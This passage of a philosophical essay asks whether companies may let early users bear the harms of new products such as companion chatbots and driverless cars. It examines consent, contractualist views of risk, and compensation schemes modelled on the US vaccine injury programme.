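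A rough calculation suggests that the change may have been a reasonable bet even for the early babies. With the new operation, a 75% chance of living 63 years averages out to about 47 years. With the old one, a 94% chance of living 47 years averages out to about 44. But this leaves out the option of a surgeon elsewhere who had already learned the switch. A baby might have done better there, but parents could ask for that only if someone told them the local team was still learning.

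Most product releases do not go through an ethics committee, and it is not always clear whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes a hospital that gives half its nurses a checklist to measure the checklist's effect on patient care, and notes that people disagree about whether this is research. Software companies often run similar comparisons. A committee does not need to review every change of button colour, but a company that releases a product partly to find out whether it harms people is doing something much closer to a trial.

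There are four common defences of asking early users to bear the harm that learning requires. They apply very differently to a paid tester who knows the risks, a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every night, and a pedestrian who crosses the road near a driverless car.

### Early users consent

The argument from consent has four premises:

- Early users know that the product may fail in ways nobody has seen.
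- They choose to use it anyway and could reasonably have declined.
- The people who make this choice are also the people who suffer the harm.
- Someone who freely accepts a risk has no complaint of unfairness if things go badly.

*Consent in Clinical Research* points out that many experiments on people would infringe their rights without their consent. But van de Poel's objection to the first premise is that nobody can disclose an unknown failure.

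A defender can reply that people can consent to uncertainty itself. If a product has run 100,000 times without a known failure, the company can tell early users that the true failure rate could still be about three in 100,000, that it may have missed some failures, and that it does not know how bad one would be. Volunteers in a first drug trial accept this kind of uncertainty. The reply is sound, but such consent requires much more than a sentence in terms of service that few people read.

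The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a different account of why choice matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on contractualism. In his example, a city has to remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. The warning makes one resident curious, and she climbs over the barrier and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks she bears responsibility because she had a real opportunity to avoid the harm, and people have good reason to want such opportunities. Even if removing the waste in secret would have caused fewer injuries, most people think the city should give the warning, because secrecy treats residents as unable to make decisions about their own safety. For the same reason, a company should not hide known faults from early users merely because some would react badly.

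The paid tester meets all four premises if she can afford to refuse the work, but her consent may still not be enough. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* argues that a job with significant physical risk must have social value beyond the pay, because otherwise the employer uses the worker as a mere means. Testing emergency brakes would meet this requirement more easily than testing a dangerous toy.

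A 15-year-old is too young to consent on her own. Medical researchers would normally need a parent's permission as well as hers, but Adam Raine's father did not learn what his son had been discussing with ChatGPT until after Adam died. Dependence on a chatbot could also make it harder for her to stop using it, so the right to withdraw would protect her less when she most needed it. The pedestrian did not consent to anything. People who walk in a city accept some risk from traffic, but not every new risk a company adds.

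### Early users gain early access

Early users also get the product's benefits first. If those benefits outweigh the risk for them, the argument goes, they have already been compensated for bearing it. The Declaration of Helsinki similarly lets doctors try an unproven treatment on a patient who has no effective alternative. People who took a new COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021 accepted some unknown risk, but they got protection while the disease was spreading.

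This defence adds up the benefits to a whole group, although only some of its members are harmed. A user who dies in the first week has hardly benefited, and the other users' enjoyment does not compensate her. Defenders can answer that the bargain has to be good for each person when she makes it, not in hindsight. The defence then becomes a version of the argument from small prior risks, and it requires evidence that each kind of user can expect to gain.

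The tester may not want the product, but her wages can compensate her in place of early access. The teenager's case has a serious problem, because nobody knows whether the chatbot is better for her than whatever she would otherwise do with her evenings. The pedestrian gets no ride, but she benefits if the car is less likely than a human driver to hit her. Waymo's 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians is good evidence of this benefit in the cities where it operates. Cruise had driven too few miles by October 2023 to establish much about serious injuries to pedestrians.

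### Everyone is an early user of something

Almost everyone benefits from medicines, aircraft and electrical appliances that harmed earlier users. If each person also takes a turn as an early user, the burdens may even out over a lifetime, and nobody can fairly accept the benefits while refusing ever to take a turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on contractualism uses a similar argument to answer Jeb, an invented Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Jeb gains nothing from air travel, but he gains from living in a society where people can pursue their own ways of life, even when these create small risks for others.

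Taking turns as early users can even out people's risks without evening out the harm they suffer. Suppose everyone is an early user of 1,000 products, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. Everyone then bears the same lifetime risk of about one in 1,000, but about one person in 1,000 dies while the rest lose nothing, and the person who dies cannot make up for it by being a late user next time. Taking turns works much better for harms such as slow routes and lost documents.

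People also do not take equal turns at going first. In bandit models, a group with poor alternatives can end up doing most of the experimenting. People with money or connections can often avoid it. Gawande admitted that when his baby son needed follow-up care for a heart problem, he chose a senior specialist over the trainee, although he knew that trainees need patients to learn on.

A defender could accept all this and argue only that risk should be shared equally. This much stronger position is more a demand for change than a defence of current practice. Companies would have to check whether the same neighbourhoods, age groups or income groups repeatedly go first, and choose different ones if they do.

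A professional tester repeatedly goes first, so whether it is fair to ask her to bear the risk depends on her consent and pay, not on whether other people take a turn. A 15-year-old has had little time to benefit from the risks other people took by going first. Companies chose San Francisco and Phoenix, so pedestrians there encountered driverless cars years before most Americans did, and nobody has arranged for people elsewhere to take the next risk.

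### Each person's risk is small enough

The remaining defence, which doesn't depend on consent or turns, is that each user's risk is small. If ten million people each use a product once a day, and 190 failures occur before a fix, each person's chance of experiencing one is about 19 in a million. People accept larger risks for minor conveniences. If the product's benefit to each person more than makes up for that risk, it seems that a company could justify the release to every one of them beforehand.

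But somebody will almost certainly be harmed. Under *contractualism*, which Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), actions must follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, so a million people's headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death. It is normally unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on somebody else. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure these burdens by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the outcomes that people can be expected to suffer (*ex post*).

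Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the use of prospects with an example about vaccines. One million children will die of a virus unless they receive one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but cannot help 1,000 others, whose names are already known.

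Vaccine 1 is the best choice if we judge by outcomes, because about 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But Vaccine 2 gives each child better prospects. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) gives full health a value of 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0, which makes Vaccine 2 worth 9.99 to each child and Vaccine 1 worth 8. A parent with a single sick child would choose Vaccine 2, and Frick argues that choosing for a million children is just making that choice a million times. Nobody could make that argument to the 1,000 named children under Vaccine 3.

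Scanlon originally rejected judging a rule by each person's prospects beforehand. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) explains his objection with a rule that picks a few people at random and forces them into painful, dangerous medical experiments. The rule might improve everyone's prospects, since each person would probably benefit from the discoveries and is unlikely to be picked, yet it seems plainly wrong. Judging by outcomes is also difficult, because almost any useful activity on a large scale, including driving and flying, will kill some people. Scanlon later changed his mind, and Rüger notes that he credited an early version of Frick's article. Scanlon's *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) discusses how contractualism should deal with risk.

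James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualism. Judging policies by their outcomes makes most of them hard to justify, while judging them by people's prospects can look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, concludes that the dilemma can't be avoided, because any workable rule for everyday risks must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. Suikkanen suggests counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with.

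Rüger's objection is the most relevant to new products. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of which will not stop a bullet. You must let him shoot either at that box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave the people in them with minor disfigurements. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. If a life in full health is worth 10 and a disfigured life 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the prospects view, you should therefore let the person in the weak box die, only because nobody can see who it is.

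A developer is in a similar position when a product is dangerous to a small group that it has not identified. If one user in 1,000 is especially vulnerable and the product will seriously harm one in 100 of those, the average risk is one in 100,000. The developer could keep the risk sounding this small by never finding out who the vulnerable users are. Frick's view limits this abuse. Rüger reports Frick's example of a vaccine that won't help some children. Frick thinks doctors may skip a test that could identify those children if it is very expensive. A developer that can get the information cheaply doesn't have that excuse. If it can estimate its users' ages or detect signs of a crisis, it should judge the risk to teenagers or distressed people separately.

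A company may be justified in releasing a product because the risk is small, but once it has recognised several incidents, it has to ask whether users' prospects are still good enough to keep the product in use while it prepares a response.

The tester can usually accept her risk on either view, because she could have refused and the pay improves her prospects. The teenager's case depends on her own risk rather than the average user's. The pedestrian can object on the prospects view if the cars make her less safe. If early cars are slightly more dangerous than human drivers but later ones will be much safer, a 25-year-old pedestrian may gain over her lifetime, while an 85-year-old may face the early risk but not live to benefit. People also differ in how much risk they will accept for a given gain. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) argues that some could therefore reasonably reject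 any single threshold for a "small" risk.

### What compensation can do

Compensation can bring the two views closer. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, returns to Jeb and imagines that he loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, and $500,000 would fully compensate for it. An airline fund could give everyone 50 cents beforehand or pay $500,000 afterwards to each person injured. With ten injuries expected, both options cost $5 million and are worth 50 cents to each person in advance.

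The prospects view gives no reason to prefer the second scheme. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents had already compensated him, and takes this as an objection to the whole view. A defender of the view could say that most people fear large losses and would choose the insurance. Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger payment beforehand would satisfy them but still leave Jeb with one arm and very little money.

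On the outcomes view, full compensation can make a risky activity acceptable by removing the victim's complaint, but it cannot do this when the victim dies. Endörfer argues that an activity expected to kill people may still be acceptable if forbidding it would lead to more deaths. A driverless car that reduces road deaths meets this standard, but a companion chatbot that is pleasant for millions of people and contributes to a few deaths does not, unless it also prevents deaths or comparable harm. The standard is demanding but seems right for products that people use mainly for entertainment. Compensation does not make every nonfatal risk acceptable either. For example, it is wrong to shoot at strangers' legs even if the shooter then pays their medical bills.

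### The American vaccine injury programme

The US Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the vaccine market. The program compensates the few people harmed by a widely beneficial product. An injured person files a claim against the government in a special court and does not have to show that anyone was at fault. They must usually do this before they can sue the manufacturer.

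The programme gets its money from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella dose is $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax but can include it in the price, so in practice later patients and their insurers help to compensate the people whom the vaccines injure. By 2025 the programme had paid about $5 billion to some 12,000 people, or roughly $400,000 each. Since 2006 it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed.

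Claimants have less to prove when the injury is a familiar one. The government keeps a table of recognised injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. If a case matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government shows another cause. In any other case, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, by presenting a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect and suitable timing.

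This arrangement is hardest on the first people to suffer a new kind of harm, because the table covers only harms already known from earlier victims. Congress partly corrected this. When the government adds an injury to the table, people have two years to claim for cases from up to eight years before the addition. Any scheme for AI products would need a similar rule so that the first victims, whose injuries provide the evidence for later claims, can claim too.

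People harmed by COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 had to use a different federal programme with much stricter rules. They had to apply within a year of vaccination and provide "compelling" scientific evidence, and the programme did not cover legal fees or pain and suffering. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims about COVID-19 vaccines and treatments and had paid only a few dozen. Many of these claims may have been unfounded. Even so, fairness requires stronger protection for the earliest users of a new product, and they had weaker protection than people who received vaccines with decades of evidence behind them.

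It is also hard to prove who was harmed by a product when the same harm happens without it. In the earlier example, a chatbot raised the rate of depression among ten million users from 5% to 6%. The chatbot harmed 100,000 of the 600,000 people who became depressed, so the chance that it harmed any one of them was only one in six. If each had to prove that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, all 600,000 would lose. A fund could instead pay each of them one-sixth of the full amount. The people the chatbot harmed would get too little and the others would get money they weren't owed, but the company would pay for the harm it caused.

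Money also leaves much of the harm unrepaired. The vaccine programme pays $250,000 for a death. Congress set that amount in 1986 and had not raised it by 2025, although prices had nearly tripled. The philosopher Robert Nozick defined full compensation as an amount that leaves the victim no worse off than before, and no amount does that for a dead child or her parents. Families may also want an explanation, an apology or a change to the product, and they may get none of these from a settlement.

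Compensation works best for the tester, whose employer knows who she is and can insure her in advance. Her hazard pay should not replace this insurance, just as 50 cents does not settle Jeb's claim. The pedestrian can usually identify the company whose car hit her, and Cruise reportedly settled with the woman its car dragged for $8 million or more. The teenager or her family would find it hardest to prove the cause, and by the time they succeed, the company may no longer be able to pay. A developer could make sure money is available by buying insurance or paying into a fund before release.

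### What late users owe

Late users get a safer product partly because other people were harmed. It seems fairer for late users to pay a small amount each than for a few early victims to bear the whole loss. It is not obvious that they owe this money, since they did not cause the harm or ask anyone to suffer it, and people do not usually owe money for benefits they never requested. But they choose to buy the product, and its price is too low if it leaves out the cost of making it safe.

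Compensation could cost very little per use. Suppose the product in the running example seriously injures 190 people before a fix, and each receives $400,000, about the average in the vaccine programme. The total of $76 million, spread over the next year's 3.65 billion uses, is about two cents a use. Compensation would cost more for a product with many dangerous faults, which would give its developer a reason to find them before release.

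The developer should bear the main responsibility, because it decides when to release the product and profits from it. If a levy on users let the developer stop paying for its own carelessness, early harm would be more likely. A better arrangement would charge each developer according to its own safety record and let it recover what it can through its prices.

Late users can also help to reduce the next group's losses by reporting failures and, with proper privacy protection, letting developers study their use. These duties are modest compared with what early victims lost, and they depend on the developer using that information to learn. Research ethicists hold that a badly designed study is unethical even if its subjects consent, because it exposes them to risk without producing useful knowledge. Similarly, a company that says it is releasing a product early to learn from its use, but does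 not monitor the harm or investigate reports, cannot justify its users' injuries as a way of gaining useful knowledge.
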